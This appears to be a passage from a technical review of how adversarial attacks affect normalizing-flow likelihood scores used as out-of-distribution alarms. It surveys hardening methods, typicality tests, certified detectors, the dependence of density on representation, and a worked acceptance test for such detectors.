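Averaging the densities of two models, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially, would give nearly the same scores as hybrid training. The averaged density is at least half of either density, so its score is at most one bit per image worse than the better of the two. On CIFAR-10, that guarantees average scores of about 3.4, 4.9, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.8 at budgets 0 to 8, against the hybrid model's 3.6, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3 and 5.9. Hybrid training may therefore have led Glow to model clean and attacked images as two separate groups, each with its own typical score. Such a model never gives an attacked image a catastrophic score, but a detector based on its scores would still flag the image.

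The adversarially trained model's high threshold also lets more unfamiliar images through. The counting argument for raising attacks shows that almost no noise image can pass a threshold of 4.65 with a budget of 4. At a threshold of 5.75, it shows this only for budgets up to 1.

Pope and colleagues also generated images with an adversarially trained model and scored them with a model trained on clean images. These images scored about as badly as attacked ones, which suggests that adversarial training makes a model fit the distribution of attacked images, as the linear flow also predicts.

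### The trade-off in a spherical Gaussian

Suppose the data follow a spherical Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, and measure all distances in units of its standard deviation $\sigma$, including the $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$. The best lowering attack moves an input at distance $r$ from the mean straight outwards to $r + \epsilon$. A flow fitted to the attacked data keeps the same mean, but its variance in every direction grows from 1 to

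$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(r+\epsilon)^2]}{D} = 1 + \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[r] + \epsilon^2}{D},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is close to $\sqrt{D}$.

If training inflates the variance by a factor $c$, the average score of clean data falls by

$$\frac{D}{2}\left(\log c + \frac{1}{c} - 1\right),$$

and an attack lowers the average score by a further $D\alpha/(2c)$. A larger $c$ makes the score steadier but worsens the fit to clean data. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 5, $\alpha$ is about 0.19. Setting $c = 1+\alpha$ costs 22 nats on clean data and reduces the drop from an attack from 290 nats to 244.

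Pope and colleagues state that $m$ rounds of adversarial training multiply the variance by $(1+\alpha)^m$. This holds only if each round attacks the data as perturbed by earlier rounds, with a budget that grows in proportion to the data's spread. Ten such rounds would multiply the variance by 5.6 and reduce the attack's effect to 51 nats, but would lower the log-likelihood of clean data by 1,390 nats. They would also move a typical input by about 76, although a real attacker may move it by only 5.

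The minimax objective above attacks clean data in every round. The best attack on a spherical Gaussian points directly away from the mean, whatever variance the flow has learned, so the second round produces the same attacked data as the first. The variance therefore rises to $1+\alpha$ in the first round and stays there. According to the published theorem, enough rounds will make the score arbitrarily steady, but the theorem relies on the variance growing repeatedly, so it doesn't apply to this procedure.

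### Why a steadier score can leave the alarm unchanged

After this training, the score of an input at distance $r$ from the mean is

$$\text{constant} - \frac{r^2}{2c}.$$

The score still falls as $r$ grows, so the flow ranks all inputs in the same order. A threshold that flags 1% of clean data corresponds to the same distance from the mean for every value of $c$. Once the operator resets the threshold, the alarm therefore flags the same inputs as before, with or without an attack.

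In the example, training reduces the attack's effect from 290 nats to 244, but it also reduces the standard deviation of clean scores from 39 nats to 33, so the attack still moves a typical input by 7.4 standard deviations. Training neither helps nor hinders attacks that raise scores, because an abnormal input has to cover the same distance.

If the Gaussian has a thin axis, adversarial training does change the ranking, though not clearly for the better. In the two-dimensional example with variances 1 and 0.01, one round at a budget of 0.3 raises the thin axis's variance to about 0.15 and hardly changes the other. Before training, an alarm set to flag 1% of clean data goes off for inputs more than 0.30 from the mean along the thin axis. After training, that distance grows to about 1.0. The attack on the input at $(1, 0.1)$ no longer causes a false alarm, but the alarm now misses a real anomaly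 at $(0, 0.5)$, five standard deviations from the mean, even without an attack.

To count as a more robust detector, a hardened deep flow would have to improve on the original after both models' thresholds have been reset to the same false-alarm rate on clean data. The comparison needs three figures from each model:

- the share of normal images that the alarm flags after a lowering attack;
- the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it misses without an attack;
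- the share of flagged out-of-distribution inputs that pass after a raising attack.

The attacks have to use the gradients of the model under test and should be stronger than the attack used in training. None of the three figures can be obtained from Pope and colleagues' averages.

In image compression, by contrast, a steadier score is useful in itself because it keeps files small. Xia and colleagues regularized the multi-scale part of an integer discrete flow and raised its compression ratio under ten steps of PGD from 1.04 to 1.40, which lowers the bits per dimension from about 7.7 to 5.7. They report robustness about 5% better than with adversarial training and almost no loss on clean images.

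### Flows with built-in limits on stretching

Another remedy is to limit how strongly the flow can stretch an image. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) builds flows from blocks that compute $x + g(x)$, where the Lipschitz constant of $g$ stays below 1. This limit makes each block invertible and prevents it from more than doubling the distance between two inputs. *Implicit Normalizing Flows* (2021) points out that $N$ blocks therefore can't magnify a change by more than $2^N$. For sixteen blocks, that bound is 65,536, which is far too loose to give much assurance of robustness.

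*Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (2025) lists similar bounds for other designs. A continuous flow that runs for a time $T$ and whose velocity network has Lipschitz constant $K$ can magnify a change by a factor of at most $e^{KT}$. For Glow, the paper gives the product of the norms of the model's weight matrices, but this bound can't hold for affine coupling layers, which have no global bound according to the theorem by Behrmann and colleagues.

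A bound on stretching limits how far an attack can lower the latent term. If the map magnifies no distance by more than $L$, a change of length $d$ lowers the latent term by at most

$$L\,d\,\|z\| + \tfrac{1}{2}L^2 d^2.$$

(Xia and colleagues give the same bound but omit the $L^2$ from the last term.)

However, a flow that fits its data well can't have a very small $L$. If a flow scores clean CIFAR-10 images at 3.4 bits per dimension and maps them to the usual distance of about 55 from the centre, its volume term requires it to stretch at least one direction by 0.39 latent units per grey level. With $L = 0.39$, the bound permits a loss of about 0.7 bits per dimension at a budget of one grey level, and nearly 12 at a budget of 8. The actual losses could be smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

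*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves a related limit. A flow that starts from a Gaussian, which is connected, can closely approximate data in two separate clusters only by stretching or shrinking some distances a great deal. The same is true of any other shape that no continuous, invertible map could make from a Gaussian. A more stable flow can therefore represent fewer kinds of data well.

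When Xia and colleagues attacked a Residual Flow directly on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 3, its average score still worsened by 5 bits per dimension. Glow's score worsened much more, but RealNVP's worsened by about the same amount, even though RealNVP lacks the Residual Flow's bound.

Behrmann and colleagues tried a smaller change to affine coupling layers. They restricted the scale factors to between 0.5 and 1, so that no layer could shrink a value almost to nothing. The restricted model fit CIFAR-10 test images as well as the standard one did, scoring 3.50 bits per dimension against 3.51. The change also stopped the failures on the model's own samples, but the model still failed under a PGD search within the dequantization noise that used its weights to target the round-trip error. No one appears to have run a score attack against the restricted scaling, and there is little reason to expect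 much protection. Keeping scale factors above 0.5 limits how much a layer shrinks values, but an attack that lowers the score exploits directions that the map stretches.

Their other remedy, a penalty on the Jacobian, does limit stretching. For a random unit vector $v$ and a small step $h$, it adds

$$\frac{1}{h}\,\|f(x) - f(x + h v)\|$$

to the training loss, together with the same term for the inverse map. In an affine network trained to classify CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the largest singular value from 1,700 to 15 and raised the smallest from practically zero to 0.096. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 89.5% instead of 89.1%, and training took 1.26 times as long.

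Those networks were classifiers, whose loss doesn't reward stretching the way a flow's likelihood does. A random vector is also unlikely to point in the direction an attacker would choose. A version of the penalty for flows could search for the direction that is stretched most at each image and penalize the stretching along it. Behrmann and colleagues didn't test the penalty against an attack on the score, and they recommend stable architectures rather than penalties wherever a flow must work on unfamiliar data.

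A more drastic option is to remove the shortcuts in a multi-scale flow. Each shortcut predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the latent values that leave the network early. If the predicted standard deviation is small, a slight error in the mean sharply lowers the likelihood, and an attack can change both the prediction and the latent value. Without the shortcuts, however, an additive Glow trained by Xia and colleagues scored worse on clean images, at 4.38 bits per dimension compared with 3.42 with them.

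### Two-sided typicality tests

Instead of changing the flow, an operator can change how the alarm uses the score. The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues flags inputs that score unusually high as well as those that score unusually low. It takes a batch of $M$ images and measures

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, the test draws many batches of the same size from clean validation images and takes the value that 99% of them stay below. For a single image, *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the score as the distance between its log-likelihood and the average.

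For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. It did much worse on unfamiliar data with ordinary scores, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 images even in batches of 150. For Glow trained on CelebA, the scores of CIFAR images were too typical for any threshold to separate them from new faces.

Nalisnick and colleagues did not try the test against an attacker, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues did in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (2020). SVHN images fail the test because they score too high, so Zhang and colleagues doubled the images' contrast, which lowers the score into the normal range. In batches of ten, the AUROC fell from 99.9% to 27.2%, and the altered images looked more typical than CIFAR-10's own test images. The attacker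 needs to know how the test works and roughly how far the score has to fall, but doesn't need gradients.

Adding noise would be a still simpler attack. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 grey levels lowered SVHN's scores from above most of CIFAR-10's to below nearly all of them, so some smaller amount must make SVHN's average score match CIFAR-10's. A batch test can also miss a single abnormal image among nine normal ones.

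Another version of the test checks whether the latent point lies at the usual distance from the centre, about $\sqrt{D}$. Zhang and colleagues defeated this version too by encoding an unfamiliar image with Glow, rescaling the latent point to exactly that distance and decoding it. The resulting image looked much like the original.

Zhang and colleagues' detector looks for patterns within the latent point. It splits the point into channels, fits a Gaussian to them and measures how far that Gaussian is from a standard one. On batches of ten images, it detected contrast-doubled SVHN with an AUROC of 100%. On single images, the AUROC was 82.6% for ordinary SVHN and 54.1% for CIFAR-100. But the contrast and rescaling attacks were designed to fool the older tests, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run an attack that follows the gradient of their new measure. They acknowledge that someone could construct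 latent points with any distribution, but argue this wouldn't necessarily defeat the detector.

### Likelihood ratios

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) compares the model with a second one, trained on randomly perturbed copies of the same data. The perturbations are meant to destroy the content of an image but leave its background statistics mostly intact. The detector's score is

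$$\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of this background model. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the contribution of the background should cancel, leaving only that of the content. The complexity correction is a similar ratio, with a file compressor in place of the background model.

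The method improved detection on images and genomic sequences, but the models were autoregressive, not flows. Serrà and colleagues object that both models have to capture the background equally well, and that the method requires tuning the amount of perturbation and a regularization term. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues found that methods that train a network on perturbed inputs fail on certain unfamiliar datasets.

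There seems to be no published attack on a likelihood ratio between two flows. In a linear flow, the ratio gives more weight to the thin axes, which should help an attacker. Suppose the data have variances 1 and 0.01, and the background model learns from copies with added noise of variance 0.01, so its variances are 1.01 and 0.02. The penalty on a squared deviation is proportional to the difference between the two models' inverse variances, which is 0.0099 along the wide axis and 50 along the thin one. The thin axis therefore counts about 5,000 times as much as the wide one, compared with 100 times in the plain score. An attacker who knows about the second model can follow the gradient of the ratio.

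### Robust and certified detectors

Most recent work on robust detection uses classifiers. *HALO* (2025) shows with a two-dimensional example that adversarial training of the classifier alone doesn't protect the detector. Training has to include attacks on both the normal data and a set of outliers. *RODEO* (2025) also trains its detector on outliers, which it adapts to the normal data. When Pope and colleagues hardened Glow, they attacked only normal images, so the training didn't teach the model to keep the scores of unfamiliar images low.

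*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that requires no retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an input and takes the median of the detector's scores. It then gives a bonus to inputs whose scores vary little between copies, but only if the median exceeds a threshold that 95% of normal validation inputs pass.

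ROSS was tested against 40-step PGD attacks in both directions, raising and lowering the score. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a plain detector based on the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 3.8% under raising attacks, and ROSS increased it to 52.7%. The best version of ROSS reached about 59% in both directions. That is a large improvement but still close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the detector also accepted 82% of the attacked out-of-distribution images. On CIFAR-100, every version had an AUROC below 50%.

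Increasing robustness also worsened detection when there was no attack. With noise of standard deviation 0.025, one version had an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% under the strongest score-raising attack. At the recommended 0.1, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%.

The ranking argument also applies to ROSS, because the bonus only raises scores that are already above the limit and so can't move any input across it. An alarm with its threshold at that limit would flag the same inputs if it used the median alone. Stoica and colleagues report that, for one detector, the bonus reduced the share of missed out-of-distribution inputs from 53.8% to 45.8% when 95% of normal inputs passed. That is possible only if their threshold was above the limit.

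ROSS was also tested against an attacker who knows about the defence. This attack averaged gradients over the random noise and targeted the ROSS score, with a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies. It did less damage than the standard attack on the underlying detector. Since an informed attacker could also use the standard attack, the weaker result means the search missed the worst inputs, and a better adaptive attack might do more damage than either.

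ROSS can be added to any score, but its noise would be a problem for a flow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, and much weaker noise already makes flows score normal images badly. The flow would probably have to be trained on noisy images first.

Median smoothing would give a flow one advantage, a guarantee that holds against every attacker. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, an attack of $\ell_2$ length $d$ can't push the true median outside the range between the $\Phi(-d/s)$ and $\Phi(d/s)$ percentiles of the unattacked noisy scores, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. With $s = 0.1$, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level gives $d/s \approx 2.2$, so the median stays between roughly the 1.5th and 98.5th percentiles. At eight grey levels, $d/s$ is about 17, and the range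 is too wide for the guarantee to be useful.

Other certificates cover only one kind of error. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that its detector rejects every adversarial input within an $\ell_2$ budget, even when the attacker knows the method, but the detector also rejects some clean inputs. The guarantee applies to inputs altered to fool a classifier, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar images that haven't been altered.

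*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies a limit on the opposite error, false alarms. Its detector, WARDEN, keeps learning from the inputs it receives. In the test, an attacker who knew the detector's code and features moved each outlier part of the way towards its nearest normal neighbour in feature space. The certificate held, and the average false-alarm rate never rose above the unattacked 5.8%. But the share of outliers that WARDEN detected fell from 61.5% without an attack to 21.6% when the attacker moved them a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. Outliers moved that far may no longer be very abnormal, and the attack changed features directly instead of producing real inputs.

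## Judging whether a likelihood score can serve as a safety signal

A threshold alarm works only if low density indicates that something is wrong with an input. Hardening a flow can make the density it assigns harder to manipulate, but it doesn't ensure that low density indicates a problem. Whether it does depends on how the system represents its inputs and on what kinds of abnormal input it will receive.

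### What a threshold on density assumes

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider a model that has learned the true density of the data exactly. The same object can be described to a model in different ways. For example, a scene can be represented as light intensities, stored pixel values or features from another network. If an invertible function turns one description into another, both contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, switching between such descriptions should never affect which objects count as anomalies.

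Density violates this principle because, by the change-of-variables formula, it falls where the new description spreads points apart and rises where that description brings them closer together.

Suppose the brightness $x$ of a scene, measured as light intensity from 0 to 1, has the density $2(1-x)$, so dark scenes are common and bright ones rare. Image files store something close to the square root of intensity, so let $z = \sqrt{x}$. The density of $z$ is then $4z(1-z^2)$. An alarm that flags the 5% of scenes with the lowest density in $x$ flags every intensity above 0.776. The same alarm in $z$ flags values below 0.127 and above 0.930, which correspond to intensities below 0.016 and above 0.866. Both alarms use the exact density and have the same false-alarm rate, but they flag different scenes. A scene with an intensity of 0.01 has one of the highest densities in $x$, yet it sets off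 the second alarm. A scene with an intensity of 0.8 sets off only the first.

A third description, $u = 1-(1-x)^2$, gives every scene the same density, so no threshold can separate them. A two-sided typicality test also fails, because every scene has exactly the average score.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, someone can choose almost any density for every point in advance. Let $s(x)$ be the density they want, which has to be continuous and stay above some positive number. They keep all coordinates but the last, and replace that one with

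$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_{<D},t)}{s(x_{<D},t)}\,dt.$$

An invertible map that stretches space by a factor of $p/s$ at each point changes the density there from $p$ to $p/(p/s) = s$. Even if the map must preserve the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, in two or more dimensions there is a continuous invertible map that exchanges the densities of any two chosen points. Knowing that a flow's latent space is Gaussian therefore isn't enough to determine which inputs are abnormal.

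Ordinary pixel values can mislead too. Le Lan and Dinh drew 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them in shades of black spread over a cube with sides of 10 colour levels. About one in 1,000 was white, and the white pixels all fell in a cube with sides of 1. Both groups had a density of about 0.001, since the white pixels were a thousand times rarer but packed into a thousandth of the volume. One particular dark grey had a density of 0.0001. A density alarm would flag only the dark grey, although a viewer would pick out the white pixels. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities require $1/1001$.)

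One objection is that stored images consist of whole numbers, and relabelling them doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't carry over directly, but someone still has to decide which values to treat as the same. For example, 256 levels spaced evenly in intensity group scenes differently from 256 levels spaced evenly in the square root of intensity.

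The theorems prove that misleading descriptions of the data exist, but they don't show that the usual ones are misleading. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to defeat a density-based detector, but they warn that bad actors could exploit the construction. An attacker would need control over the preprocessing to do so, whereas PGD requires control only over the input.

### Choosing a representation to supply the missing assumption

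As a remedy, Le Lan and Dinh favour dividing the density by a second density that describes where anomalies are likely to be. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Thresholding the density alone is the special case in which the second density is uniform.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) uses this special case to defend density as an anomaly score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector at any false-alarm rate ranks inputs by the ratio of the anomalies' density to the normal data's density. If the anomalies are uniform in the chosen space, their density is constant, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by how low the normal data's density is. In the brightness example, the first alarm is optimal if anomalies are spread evenly over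 intensity, and the second if they are spread evenly over its square root.

Järve and colleagues call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent", so they agree with Le Lan and Dinh on the mathematics. They suspect that a suitable space always exists but leave the proof for later. Their argument doesn't show that a detector would withstand a raising attack, because an attacker searches for the highest score they can reach rather than spreading inputs evenly.

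The chosen space usually consists of features from a pretrained network. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on such features and used its likelihood to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 73.1% with CIFAR-100.

How well a likelihood score detects unfamiliar images can depend heavily on the encoder, the network that turns each image into a short list of numbers for the density model to score. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) took ImageNet as the normal data and scored four unfamiliar datasets, using the same kind of density model with different encoders. The average AUROC was 63.8% with an encoder called MAE, 87.2% with DINO and 93.2% with DINOv2. For photographs of plants from iNaturalist, the AUROC was 41.4% with MAE, which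 is worse than guessing, and 99.3% with DINOv2.

The distance to the nearest training images gave averages of 66.6%, 87.3% and 93.1% with the same three encoders, so the density model added almost nothing. A fixed representation can supply the assumption that a threshold needs, but the operator can only check that assumption by testing it on examples of the anomalies that matter. The review *Machine Learning* likewise warns that even perfect density estimation doesn't guarantee good detection.

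### Likelihood as a filter for attacks on a classifier

An operator may also want to use a likelihood score to protect a classifier, by rejecting images that an attacker has altered to get the wrong label. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, built a version of Glow with a separate Gaussian in the latent space for each class. The model scores an image under every class and picks the class with the highest score, but rejects the image if its overall likelihood is too low.

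Training with maximum likelihood alone produced a poor classifier, with 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, while encoding the whole image takes more than 10,000, so learning the classes barely improves the likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues tried giving classification more weight in training, and also tried keeping the class information in a small, separate part of the latent space. These models reached 83.2% and 84.0% on CIFAR-10, and about 99% on MNIST.

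They then attacked both models with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients to find a small change that alters the label, and the boundary attack, which needs only the system's decisions. The boundary attack starts from an image that already gets the result the attacker wants and moves it towards the image under attack while keeping that result. They ran each attack once against the classifier alone and once against the classifier and the alarm together. On CIFAR-10, they limited the change to an $\ell_2$ length of 33 grey levels, or about 0.6 levels per value if spread evenly.

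The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and also got past the alarm, as a range over the two models.

| Dataset | Attack | Aimed at the classifier only | Aimed at the classifier and the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

A tester who used only the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 would report that the likelihood threshold stopped at least 94% of attacks. The boundary attack evaded it every time, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of real test images.

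The MNIST models are less robust than Fetaya and colleagues suggest. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, and the boundary attack that did not target the alarm succeeded in 36% to 43% of cases. The version that also targeted the alarm was weaker because every intermediate image had to avoid triggering it.

One experiment blended pairs of real images from different classes to explain the difference between the datasets. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two originals, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had no blend that triggered the alarm. On CIFAR-10, none of the 1,179 pairs had a blend that triggered it, and the blends scored slightly higher on average than real photographs. This fits the finding that graying an image raises its score, since averaging two unrelated photographs also lowers the contrast.

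A further experiment put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of these images correctly, but, as on CIFAR-10, it gave blends higher likelihoods than real images. The failure therefore comes from the amount of detail unrelated to the class, not from the difficulty of classification.

Fetaya and colleagues prove that even an almost perfect model gives no guarantee, using an example with two classes of points in $d$ dimensions. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and $1+\Delta$, and a small share $\lambda_1$ lies in the ball inside it. Class 1 lies far outside the shell, except for a much smaller share $\lambda_2$ in the same ball. The model represents class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell together.

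For example, take $d = 3{,}072$, $\Delta = 0.01$, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-6}$. In so many dimensions, almost all the volume is in the shell, so the model puts only about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of class 0's probability in the ball. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model is small, about 0.01 nats. Yet a point in the ball belongs to class 0 with odds of 1,000 to 1, and the model assigns it to class 1 with odds of about 19 million to 1. An attacker can move almost any point of class 0 into the ball by changing its length by 1%. The move also multiplies the model's likelihood by about 19 million, so an alarm for low scores can't detect it.

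### A flow that watches another network

A flow can score the activations of the network that processes an image, which are the values its internal units compute, instead of the image itself. In *DAAIN* (von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues, 2021), the network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person and so on. The flow learns the density of a fixed, secret sample of up to 1,784 of the network's activations.

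The raw likelihood didn't separate normal from abnormal inputs. Von Baußnern and colleagues therefore used the flow only to produce latent codes and measured in several ways how unusual each code was. The best AUROC was 100% for fog and upside-down images, 85% for frost and 67% for changed colours.

Attacks on the network were harder to detect. The detection AUROC was 85% for a single-step attack but only 57% for an untargeted five-step attack, even though the five-step attack had an average per-pixel success rate of 73%. The AUROC was 52% for another five-step attack, designed to make the network predict people.

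These figures are optimistic in two respects. They come from the best configuration for each disturbance, while the best single configuration averaged 75% over all of them. The method also sets a new threshold for each disturbance, which an operator can't do without knowing which disturbance will occur. Although the attacker knew nothing about the detector, three of the four attacks still had an AUROC below 58%, so keeping the sample secret wasn't enough to make them detectable.

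### What the authors of current systems tested

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) fit a RealNVP-type flow to features from a medical image classifier. With abdominal CT scans as the normal data, the AUROC was 93.8% across eight other kinds of medical image. It was 100% for very different images, such as skin photographs, but 78.2% for CT scans of the same organs from another angle.

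A second benchmark used brain MRI scans of adults with glioma, a type of tumour, as the normal data. The flow's AUROC was 84.6%. It perfectly separated the normal scans from scans with motion artifacts and scans of other body parts, but its AUROC was only 60.1% for patients from sub-Saharan Africa and 59.0% for stroke patients. Catching 95% of all the out-of-distribution scans would require flagging 67.7% of the normal ones. Lotfi and colleagues tested only accidental changes.

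*CLIP-Flow* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects AI-generated images with a flow on features from CLIP, a widely used image encoder. When the flow was trained only to give natural images a high likelihood, its average precision over 19 test sets was 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing when natural and generated images are equally common. Yuan and colleagues then removed some frequencies from natural images and trained the flow to give these altered images a low likelihood, which raised the average precision to 95.6%. After this training, the score no longer measures how likely a natural image is. The detector relies on the altered images resembling generated ones, and it was not tested against anyone trying to disguise a generated image.

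*FlowGuard*, the alarm for attempts to copy an intrusion detection model, was tested on CIFAR-10 images instead of network traffic. Two copying attacks sent 200 synthetic queries each, and the alarm caught 96.5% of the queries from one and 100% from the other. It also flagged 17% of 200 normal queries. Half of the queries in each test were attacks, so 85% of alarms were real. If only 1% of queries were attacks, about one alarm in 18 would be real. The test included no attacker who optimized queries against the density model.

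*FlowPure* uses continuous flows to clean attacked images before they reach a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the version trained on PGD attacks kept accuracy at 92.2% when the attacker didn't know about the cleaning. Against an attacker who had the gradients of both the cleaner and the classifier, accuracy fell to 1.2%. A version that adds random noise kept 43.1% on average, but only 21.9% if the attacker could submit each image ten times and needed just one success.

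*FlowPure* also includes a detector, which identified PGD attacks almost perfectly. The detector measures how fast the flow starts to move the image, not the likelihood, and the attackers in the test did not know about it.

| System | What the flow works on | What the test included | Did an attacker aim at the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetaya and colleagues | Pixels | Attacks on a classifier and its alarm | Yes |
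| Von Baußnern and colleagues | Activations of another network | Corruptions, and attacks on that network | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Learned features | Accidental changes in medical scans | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Learned features | Generated and processed images | No |
| *FlowGuard* | Pixels | Synthetic queries from two copying attacks | No |
| *FlowPure* | Pixels | Attacks on a classifier, with and without knowledge of the cleaning | No, the informed attacker aimed at the label |

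The good results on learned features come from tests in which no attacker tried to change the score. An attacker who did would follow the gradient through both the encoder and the flow.

### An acceptance test

The following steps, taken in this order, turn the separate tests into a decision about one system.

1. **Name the threat.** Write down which inputs count as anomalies, how common they are, and who might alter an input. State what that person knows, how much they may change, and whether they want false alarms, misses or both.
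2. **Fix the threshold.** Set it on separate normal data at a false-alarm rate that the operator can live with. Freeze the preprocessing and the encoder at the same time, since a change in either one changes the density.
3. **Run both attacks against the whole system.** Use the lowering and raising attacks that Pope and colleagues introduced, with gradients that pass through every component the attacker knows about. If the alarm protects a classifier, the attack has to produce the wrong label and pass the alarm at once. Include at least one attack that needs no gradients.
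4. **Check round trips.** Run the round-trip check and the 64-bit rescoring on the attacked inputs, and list numerical failures separately. An input that gets past the alarm through a numerical failure still counts as a miss.
5. **Report false alarms and misses at the fixed threshold.** Give them as counts for the expected mix of inputs, before and after each attack. For every input, count the attack that worked best.
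6. **Apply a rejection rule written before the test.** It should limit both the number of flagged inputs and the number of missed anomalies.

The number of attacked anomalies limits what the test can establish. If none of 100 gets past the alarm, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### An invented example

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, and 100 of them (1%) are anomalous. The alarm flags 5% of normal inputs and 90% of anomalies. It therefore flags 495 normal inputs and 90 anomalies, 585 in total, and misses 10 anomalies. The staff can review 600 inputs a day, and the operator will accept at most 20 missed anomalies. The operator rejects the alarm if it exceeds either limit, with or without an attack.

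In the lowering test, the attacker alters 1,000 of the normal inputs, and the alarm flags 95% of them. In the raising test, the attacker alters the anomalies, and the alarm misses 80 of the 90 it would otherwise have caught.

| Situation | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies flagged | All flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 495 | 90 | 585 | 15.4% | 10 |
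| Lowering attack | 1,395 | 90 | 1,485 | 6.1% | 10 |
| Raising attack | 495 | 10 | 505 | 2.0% | 90 |
| Both attacks | 1,395 | 10 | 1,405 | 0.7% | 90 |

Without an attack, the alarm meets both limits. Under the lowering attack, it fails the first. It still catches 90 anomalies, but they are mixed in with false alarms among 1,485 flagged inputs. If the staff review 600 of those inputs at random, they find only about 36 of the anomalies and miss the other 54.

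The raising attack breaks the second limit and is harder to notice. Alarms fall by only 14%, from 585 to 505, which the operator could mistake for an ordinary quiet day. To discover the change, the operator would need to examine a random sample of the accepted inputs. Only 90 of the 9,495 accepted inputs are anomalous, so a sample of 100 would contain about one.

### Accidents, attackers and second signals

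A likelihood score that fails under attack may still be good enough for detecting accidental anomalies, because a faulty scanner doesn't search for the change that moves the score most. If only accidents matter, the operator can test the score on realistic disturbances, such as grain, blur and new equipment, instead of the two attacks, and judge each kind of anomaly separately. For example, the flow by Lotfi and colleagues looks usable for catching scans of the wrong body part but not unfamiliar diseases. The risk is also lower in many tables of measurements, where Kim and colleagues found that abnormal rows rarely score higher than normal ones.

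Attackers who don't know about the defence fall between these cases. *FlowPure* treats them as the more realistic threat and questions whether fully informed attackers should be the main benchmark. That is reasonable for a system whose design stays private, but the drop from 92.2% to 1.2% shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. A report should give both figures so that the operator knows how much protection would be lost if the design leaked.

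The score can also be one of several signals, and how the system combines them matters. Suppose the hypothetical system adds a second alarm that also flags 5% of normal inputs and 90% of anomalies. Its errors are independent of the first alarm's, and the attacks on the flow don't affect it.

| Rule | No attack | Lowering attack | Raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow's alarm alone | 495 false alarms, 90 caught | 1,395 false alarms, 90 caught | 495 false alarms, 10 caught |
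| Flag if either alarm goes off | 965 false alarms, 99 caught | 1,820 false alarms, 99 caught | 965 false alarms, 91 caught |
| Flag only if both go off | 25 false alarms, 81 caught | 70 false alarms, 81 caught | 25 false alarms, 9 caught |

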